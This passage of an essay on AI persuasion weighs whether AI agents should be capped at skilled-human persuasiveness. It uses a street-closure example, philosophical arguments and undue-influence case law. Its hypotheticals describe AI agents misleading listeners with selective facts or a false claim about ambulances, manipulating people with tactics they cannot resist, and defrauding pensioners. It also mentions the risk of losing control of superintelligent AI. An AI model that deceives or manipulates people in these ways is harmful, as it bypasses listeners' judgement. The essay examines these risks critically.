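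But the participants in the Claude experiment had already agreed to take part. Someone who gets an unexpected text can ignore it, and a label may make that more likely. Josh Justice, who runs a company that helps human volunteers text voters, told NPR that a disclaimer makes AI texting more ethical but "defeats the purpose". The Wisconsin assistant introduced itself as virtual, and about 1% of people replied, but there was no unlabelled version to compare it with. A trial that randomly labelled the first message and counted replies would show whether disclosure reduces AI's total influence by reducing the share of people who engage.

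### Repeated conversations

An agent can also talk to the same person repeatedly. Convos says that voters can text its assistants again at any point in a campaign, and Santalucia says that some people talk to his for hours. Chen and colleagues, who tested only single conversations, expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust and feel attached to them, but add that keeping people engaged for that long would be expensive.

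Repeated conversations may add to the effect or only maintain it. If 14% of a 9.7-point effect lasts, one conversation leaves a shift of about 1.4 points. Ten conversations would leave about 14 points if the lasting effects added up, but only 1.4 if each one restored what had faded. In either case, a campaign could hold the last conversation the day before the vote, so that little of its effect would fade in time. A cap on each conversation would allow both the repetition and the timing. Human volunteers could do the same, but few campaigns have enough of them to contact every undecided voter ten times.

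### Strength or scale

If about 1% of people will talk to a campaign's AI, and fewer as they receive more texts, a cap is not urgent for mass political texting. Doubling the AI's persuasiveness there matters no more than doubling the number of people who reply. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the number of people who see digital content varies far more than how persuasive it is.

A cap makes more sense where the audience is small or already listening, as on the café owner's street or when a bank's chatbot advises a customer who came to it for help. The persuader can't make up for weaker arguments there by reaching many more people, so capping its persuasive power limits most of its influence.

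A regulator could limit the number of people an agent contacts in a mass campaign. This would be much easier to enforce than a cap on persuasive strength, because phone companies and messaging platforms can count messages. Campaigns could get around the limit by splitting the work among front groups. The limit would also hurt small organisations that can't afford staff. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

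Neither limit deals well with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week, sometimes to talk about politics, so their makers don't have to buy anyone's attention. If an assistant shifted 50 million users by half a point each, the total would be 25 million points, about 13 times what the campaign agent in the worked example achieves before any of its effect fades. A cap on strength would allow this, because half a point is far below every human baseline in the experiments, and detecting such a small shift would take a very large test. A limit on contacts wouldn't apply, because the users start the conversations. The side the assistant takes is what matters in that case, and a cap on strength leaves that decision to its maker.

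## Whether a human baseline has a principled basis

Under the cap, the café owner's agent has to argue less persuasively than it could, even if everything it tells the neighbour is true. Whoever imposes this limit on her should be able to explain why persuasive strength needs a limit, and why that limit should be set at the level of skilled humans rather than higher or lower. Most arguments for a cap give good reasons to have some rule about AI persuasion, but weaker reasons to set the limit at human level.

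### Rough parity between people

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Tarsney (2024) starts from the small deceptions that people put up with. For example, a lawyer tells the jury she is confident they will find her client innocent, whether or not she believes it. A car maker advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won one from a more credible organisation.

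1. People tolerate mild deception because listeners expect it and allow for it, and because people's abilities are similar enough that nobody can gain very much by it.
2. AI can produce far more persuasive content than people can, may soon produce better content, and may come to enjoy a trust that few people have.
3. The reasons for tolerating mild deception therefore don't carry over to AI, so AI should meet stricter standards.

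His example of trust is the navigation app. He follows his so blindly that it could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants.

Tarsney's conclusion is about honesty. He does not propose a limit on persuasive power, and he does not want to ban every potentially misleading use of AI in marketing or politics. But his argument could be extended to support a cap. If the problem is that AI upsets the parity between people, a regulator could restore it by limiting AI to human persuasive power, and then tolerate the same exaggerations from an AI as from a lawyer.

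On this reading, the cap and the stricter honesty rules are alternatives, so an AI that meets the honesty rules doesn't obviously need a cap. Parity matters in the argument because it limits what people can gain by deceiving each other. An agent that gives the neighbour thirty true and representative facts isn't deceiving him, so its greater persuasive power gives it no unfair advantage. The argument therefore supports, at most, a cap on AI that is as free to exaggerate as humans are.

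Some of the reasons for stricter rules on AI than on people would apply equally to an AI that was less persuasive than the average person. Tarsney points out that mild deception between humans is hard to detect and punish. He also cites earlier work suggesting that AI could be more consistently honest than people, that its right to lie matters less, and that monitoring it may be much cheaper.

The argument is also vague about where a limit would go. Tarsney thinks that even great intellectual advantages don't give people "persuasive superpowers." Plato, for example, could not get the Syracusans to adopt the political system of his *Republic*, and Einstein could not persuade the world to abolish nuclear weapons. If he is right, skilled humans are roughly at the upper limit of the persuasive power people have learned to tolerate in each other. But parity doesn't end abruptly at that level.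 Nobody thinks elite debaters need a special law, even though their lead over ordinary survey workers is only slightly smaller than AI's lead over elite debaters.

### Tactics nobody has learned to resist

Another worry is that strong persuasion will use unfamiliar strategies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's interest. The adult may know more, reason better, have more psychological skill and be willing to ignore ethical boundaries. The paper adds that people have some defences against manipulation by other people, but that a superintelligent AI might find quite different strategies, just as AI found strategies in Go that the best players had not imagined.

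They use this to argue for AI that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. An argument for the cap would need further steps.

1. People learned to resist persuasion by dealing with other people, so they recognise flattery, false urgency and the "last one in stock".
2. An AI that is more persuasive than any human is probably using something they have not learned to resist.
3. People shouldn't have to face influence they can't defend themselves against, so AI should be no more persuasive than humans.

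The argument is weak where it infers unfamiliar tactics from persuasive strength. The best explanation so far of AI's lead over debaters is that it makes more factual claims in the same time, and people have always used many facts to argue. A new tactic, on the other hand, might stay under the cap. Suppose a message moves one listener in 20 by 60 points and has no effect on the others. Its average effect is 3 points, which is less than untrained survey workers achieved.

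A defender of the cap can reply that testers can notice the results of a tactic even when nobody can describe it well enough to search for it. The Go players could see that they had lost, even though they hadn't foreseen the program's moves. If an AI persuades people far better than any human and nobody knows how, that is a good reason to hold it back and find out. Testers can therefore use the human level as an alarm. Once they have an explanation, they can decide whether to prohibit the tactic, give listeners more time, or do nothing.

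The comparison with children also supports other remedies better than it supports a cap. Parents and teachers are far more persuasive than the children they look after, but people expect them to act in the child's interest, not to argue at a child's level. When an adult acts for someone else, English and American law generally let the child back out of most contracts. A bank's AI adviser could have a similar duty of loyalty to its customer. The café owner's agent can't be loyal to both her and the neighbour, but the neighbour could have time to reconsider before his signature became final. Neither remedy requires anyone to measure how persuasive a human expert is.

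### Fair contests and equal influence

The cap might instead protect the people on the losing side of an argument.

1. Elections, petitions and planning decisions often go to whichever side persuades more people.
2. The outcome is fairer if it depends on how good each side's case is, and how many people care about it, than if it depends on who has the better machine.
3. Uncapped AI makes the machine matter more, so a cap makes these contests fairer.

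Hackenburg and colleagues describe this worry. Tarsney thinks a party might gain a significant advantage in an election just by getting a new system a few months early.

But these contests were never equal, because a developer who wanted to keep the street open could hire a professional campaigner and the café owner couldn't. Her agent narrows that gap, and a cap would widen it again if the developer's campaigner was more persuasive than the humans in the baseline. Equal access to strong AI would deal with the complaint about machines without weakening anyone, though it would be hard to guarantee because the company that owns the best model decides who gets it and when. A cap has an advantage where equal access is impossible, but it still lets the richer side hold more conversations.

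In the United States, a government cap justified in this way would also face a constitutional objection. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred anyone from spending more than $1,000 a year on independently advocating a candidate's election or defeat. One defence of the limit was that it would help equalise people's influence on elections. The Court replied that restricting some people's speech to enhance the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

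Part of its reasoning was practical. A candidate who spends less of their own money may still outspend a rival by raising more from others, and equal spending can handicap a candidate whom voters don't know yet. A cap on AI has a similar weakness, because equally persuasive agents would not offset one side's greater fame or larger staff.

A limit on persuasive strength might be harder to defend than a limit on spending. In the same judgment, the Court mentioned the right of an organisation's members to advocate their views "in the most effective way". A persuasion cap reduces effectiveness on purpose, whereas a spending limit affects that right indirectly, by reducing how much speech people can buy.

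The comparison is imperfect. The Court rejected equal influence as a reason for restricting speech, but a government could instead defend a cap as protection for listeners. The First Amendment also doesn't bind companies that cap their own models, or other countries. Britain, for instance, limits election spending. The Court did uphold limits on contributions to candidates, because large contributions risk corruption, and public funding for presidential candidates who agree to a spending limit. By analogy, a state might offer public money to campaigns that accept a cap on their agents.

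### A clear line under uncertainty

Bengio and colleagues argue that when a risk is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown, the precautionary principle should apply, which means evaluating the risk carefully before taking it. Their examples are geoengineering and research that could make pathogens more dangerous. The same argument could be applied to persuasion.

1. Highly persuasive AI might cause severe harm, and nobody knows how likely that is.
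2. Societies have long experience of skilled human persuaders and none of stronger ones.
3. Until there is evidence that greater strength is safe, AI should stay within the range that people have experience of.

This explains the choice of human level better than the other arguments do. The line is also easy to state, and rival companies could more readily agree on "no more persuasive than a skilled human" than on a limit of 10 points, since anyone could ask why the number isn't 9 or 12. El-Sayed and colleagues favour a precautionary approach because humans don't review most AI conversations. They also note that an AI can adjust its tactics to each reply and, over a long relationship, persuade people in steps too small to notice.

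However, Bengio and colleagues are concerned about humanity losing control of superintelligent AI, which could cause extinction. An agent that is too persuasive with a street's residents about traffic does not pose that kind of risk, and a regulator can weigh its harms and benefits in the ordinary way. Regulators also cannot infer from experience with a few thousand human experts what a million copies of an agent would do. The baseline is less clear than it sounds, because someone has to choose which experts to use and what margin to allow.

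A partly arbitrary line can still be useful. A town's speed limit of 30 miles an hour is partly arbitrary, but drivers are better off with one limit than with none. This argument is fair, but it would support any number that people agreed on, including an absolute cap of 10 points. Only the appeal to experience with human persuasion favours the human level in particular, and that appeal weakens as AI persuasion becomes less like anything humans do, for example when an AI companion talks to someone every day for years.

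### Four objections

The most basic objection to a cap is that the strength of an influence doesn't make it wrong. An agent that lies to someone wrongs them even if they don't believe the lie, but it is hard to see how it would wrong them by convincing them with a sound argument, even one that would convince almost anyone. El-Sayed and colleagues report that ethicists have usually considered rational persuasion permissible because it respects people's capacity to reason, and that many regard manipulation as wrong in itself, though other considerations can outweigh the wrong. They also quote the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's ideal of a debate in which only the force of "the better argument" counts, but a cap would limit that force along with every other kind of influence.

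The best reply is that persuasive strength affects how much harm influence does, even if it doesn't make the influence wrong. Rational persuasion can lead to bad results when people lack information. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone has good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but doesn't know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The café owner's agent might give thirty true facts in favour of closing the street and none against. Tarsney counts an unrepresentative selection of true facts as deceptive, and the better the agent is at presenting them, the more it misleads the neighbour.

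A regulator can't deal with all harmful influence by policing deceptive intentions. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that accounts of manipulation as intentional trickery fit AI badly, because people generally don't think AI systems have intentions. An agent might learn to mislead people even if neither its user nor its maker wants it to. This is a reason to judge an AI by its effects on listeners, but how much it persuades them is only one of those effects.

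Another objection is that human experts in persuasion include fraudsters. If fraudsters are the people most skilled at getting pensioners to transfer their savings, a cap set at expert level allows AI to be equally good at it. The cap only sets an upper limit, however, so fraud remains illegal below it, just as dangerous driving remains illegal below the speed limit. A regulator could also measure the baseline using only honest experts, but would then need a separate standard of honesty to choose them.

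Even if the baseline excludes tricksters, the cap would miss AI agents that ruin a small share of the people they target. Tarsney notes that most scams deceive only a tiny fraction of their targets. Suppose an AI gets one pensioner in 500 to hand over everything she has. Its average effect is 0.2 percentage points, which would fall within any margin that testers could practically measure.

The baseline also depends on which humans the regulator picks, by a factor of two in the policy experiments, and it would change if humans started using AI. A critic can say that a moral limit shouldn't depend on who answered a recruitment advertisement. Courts already use a standard of this sort when they judge a surgeon by what competent surgeons do, and that standard rises as surgery improves. But they have a reason for choosing surgeons, since patients rely on having a competent one. A persuasion cap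 needs a comparable reason for its choice of group. The best candidate is the people who would otherwise be talking to the listener, such as canvassers in an election or human advisers at a bank.

How the cap should change when human experts start using AI depends on what the cap is for. Suppose canvassers who now move people by 7 points start using AI to draft their messages and move them by 12. If the cap exists because people can resist the persuasion they are used to, it should rise gradually as they get used to 12. If it exists to make contests between campaigns fair, it should rise at once, since otherwise an AI could be more persuasive when helping a canvasser than when working alone. If it is a precaution against AI's influence, it should stay at 7, and the AI-assisted canvassers probably need a cap too.

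Finally, a cap limits beneficial persuasion as much as harmful persuasion. In the fundraising experiment, holding the AI to the canvassers' level would have cost Save the Children about 15p per listener, or £15,000 for every 100,000 conversations. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to another charity, so the loss to good causes could be smaller. The cap would also limit an AI that is unusually good at getting people to take their medicine.

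A regulator could exempt good causes, but would then have to decide which causes are good. Tarsney raises a similar objection to letting AI deceive or manipulate people for their own benefit, which is that it would mean training AI to promote the beliefs and values of its developers or regulators. It is safer to exempt listeners who ask for persuasion, as the customers of a weight-loss coach do. This exemption would not cover smokers who haven't asked anyone for help. They may have the most to gain from a persuasive stranger, and the cap would deny them that benefit.

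### Strength relative to the listener

Courts have long dealt with overwhelming persuasion, but they don't compare it with what an expert could do. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a person can cancel an agreement that someone else got by exploiting that person's weakness. Judge Fleming explained the doctrine unusually clearly in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966).

In June 1964 the police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a California schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity, questioned him and released him on bail. According to his complaint, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. They said they wanted to help him and that there was no time to see a lawyer. They told him the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned at once. He resigned. The criminal charges were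 dismissed a month later, and in September he tried to return to his job.

The trial court threw out his case, but the appeal court revived it, holding that the facts he alleged, if true, could amount to undue influence. Fleming described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". The officials could have exerted it even though they had not committed fraud and were entitled to start dismissal proceedings.

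Courts consider the pressure together with the listener's susceptibility to it. A small amount of pressure may be too much for someone who is ill, grieving or exhausted. Fleming added that an ordinary person who faces extraordinary force is equally mismatched, though he noted that courts had decided few cases on excessive strength alone. This is some of the best support for the idea that strength can matter even when nobody lies.

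But Fleming was careful about what counts as excessive. A woman who buys an unfashionable dress because the saleswoman used all her wiles has to keep it, and so does a man who buys desert land after hearing glowing predictions that it will become another Palm Springs. Success in persuading someone is therefore not evidence of undue influence. He listed seven signs, several of which usually occur together:

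- the discussion takes place at an unusual or inappropriate time;
- the parties conclude the deal in an unusual place;
- the persuader insists on finishing at once;
- the persuader puts extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay;
- several people work on one listener;
- the listener has no adviser;
- the persuader says there is no time to consult one.

In one of his examples, a broker and four other people arrived at a woman's house at one in the morning and told her that a land deal would collapse unless she signed immediately. An AI agent could easily do much of the same, because it can send a message at any hour and several agents can contact the same person. These signs would be visible in a single transcript, unlike the size of a persuasive effect.

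Fleming also described how the district could have made the same request properly. The superintendent could have called Odorizzi to his office a day or two after his release, explained the law, told him he was free to see a lawyer, and let him answer the next day. The superintendent could have done all this without being any less persuasive. By the same reasoning, an agent with an extremely strong case could press it, as long as the neighbour had time and a chance to get advice.

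### Full information and enough time

Tarsney's own standard also gives the listener time, but it depends on the effect of the persuasion. For him, a person is in "semi-ideal conditions" on a question if they have all the relevant public information and enough time to think about it. He doesn't assume that they reason well or draw the right conclusion. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move someone's beliefs further from those they would endorse in these conditions, and manipulative if it does the same to their choices.

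Applied to a rating, the rule is simple. Let p be the listener's rating before the conversation, q the one they would endorse with full information and time, and s the shift that the agent causes. The agent misleads the listener if

|p + s − q| > |p − q|

If the neighbour starts at 30 and would settle at 50, an agent that moves him to 45 leaves him 5 points away instead of 20. An agent that moves him to 75 leaves him 25 points away, farther than where he started, so it has misled him even though it pushed in the right direction.

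The standard doesn't depend on the agent's intentions, or on anyone else's opinion about whether the street should close. But finding out what people would think with full information is expensive. Paying 1,000 listeners £12 an hour to each spend eight hours reading and thinking about one subject would cost £96,000, not including the cost of testing an AI. A regulator would not need human experts, who are the scarcest resource in testing a cap, but it would still have to decide which information was relevant. Some people might also end up with different views depending on what they read first. Tarsney accepts that testing every customised model this way is unrealistic.

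He would therefore use the expensive tests to train "defensive systems", AI that comments on what other AI tells people and adds missing context. To help these systems, he proposes that AI-generated content carry a record of the model that produced it, the prompt and the full original output.

This suggests another standard, based on the listener's defences. An agent could be persuasive without a fixed limit, provided that the listener stayed persuaded after hearing comments from an independent AI adviser working for them. The permitted strength would rise as advisers improved, and people who had no adviser or were less able to use one would get stricter protection.

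Tarsney thinks the adviser would have a natural advantage. Leading people towards what they would believe on reflection is usually easier than leading them away from it, because an honest adviser can draw on the facts and has no lies to keep consistent. He also warns that a hostile AI might need to succeed only once or twice. The adviser is also a persuader, so if its maker has opinions about street closures, the neighbour has exchanged one influence for another that he may trust more. A human-level cap with no exemption for advisers would also weaken the adviser, perhaps just when it had to answer a strong opponent.

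### A case in which the standards disagree

Suppose a car park company opposes the street closure and uses its own agent. Both agents talk to people like the neighbour, who start at 30 out of 100 and would stay there without a conversation. Human campaigners on either side can move them by 8 points. After a weekend with all the evidence, they would settle at 50. The café owner's agent gives accurate facts about injuries and answers questions. The company's agent says ambulances won't be able to get through, and doesn't mention that the barriers open for them.

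| | Café owner's agent | Car park company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation | 46 | 25 |
| Size of the effect | 16 points | 5 points |
| Human-level cap, no margin | Breaks it (16 is more than 8) | Complies (5 is less than 8) |
| Distance from the informed view of 50 | Falls from 20 to 4 | Rises from 20 to 25 |
| Tarsney's test | Passes | Fails |
| Rating after an independent adviser comments | 45 | 33 |
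| Effect that survives the adviser | 15 points | None |
| Signs of undue pressure | None | None |

The cap restrains the agent that informed people and permits the one that misled them. Tarsney's test and the adviser give the opposite verdicts, and undue-influence doctrine allows both agents. Most people, including many who support a cap, would probably agree with Tarsney here.

But the regulator has to act before anyone knows what people would think after a weekend with the evidence, and the result of Tarsney's test depends on that. If they would settle at 35 rather than 50, the café owner's agent has moved them from 5 points below their informed view to 11 points above it. The agent then fails the test as well as breaking the cap, while a human campaigner who moved them 8 points, to 38, would pass the test and stay within the cap.

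When the informed view lies on the persuader's side, the formula reduces to s > 2(q − p). A 16-point shift then misleads people unless their informed view is at least 8 points from where they started, while an 8-point shift misleads them unless that gap is at least 4 points. When the informed view lies on the other side, every shift misleads them, and a larger one misleads them more. Strong persuasion is therefore more likely to mislead, other things being equal, and does more damage when it does. It also does more good when people are badly informed and the persuader is right, so the cap is a better guide on subjects that listeners already understand well, where a large shift is suspicious, than on subjects they know little about.

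### Principle, proxy or precaution

The human-level cap fails as a moral principle because it permits unpersuasive lies, forbids sound arguments that are too persuasive, and makes a listener's rights depend, without justification, on how well a team of debaters performed. A related principle is sound, namely that nobody should use an overwhelming advantage to bypass another person's judgement. Fleming's opinion shows that the law has long recognised this principle. But the advantage depends on the listener, and the same agent might have it over an exhausted man at midnight but not over his neighbour the next morning.

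The cap is more convincing as a proxy for fairness, which is harder to test than persuasive strength. An unexplained lead over skilled humans is a sensible warning that an agent may be using pressure, one-sided arguments or an unfamiliar tactic. But a proxy is more useful for deciding what to investigate than what to prohibit. An agent that exceeded the baseline could be checked for accuracy, for omissions, and for whether people stay persuaded after consulting an independent adviser. The café owner's agent would pass these checks and could go on arguing. Agents below the baseline would need random checks too, or the car park company's agent would never be noticed.

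A hard limit is easiest to justify as a temporary precaution when the stakes are high, the listener hasn't asked for persuasion, and nobody can yet carry out those checks. An agent that contacts elderly people unsolicited and persuades them to move their pensions is a reasonable candidate. The case for a limit is weaker in charity fundraising, where the amounts are small and the cap measurably hurts the people the charity helps.

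Temporary rules tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, so the cap should expire on a fixed date unless the regulator justifies it again. That justification would have to include evidence that people given time, information and an independent adviser still end up with views they would reject on reflection. If they don't, the café owner's agent should be free to make the best honest argument it can.
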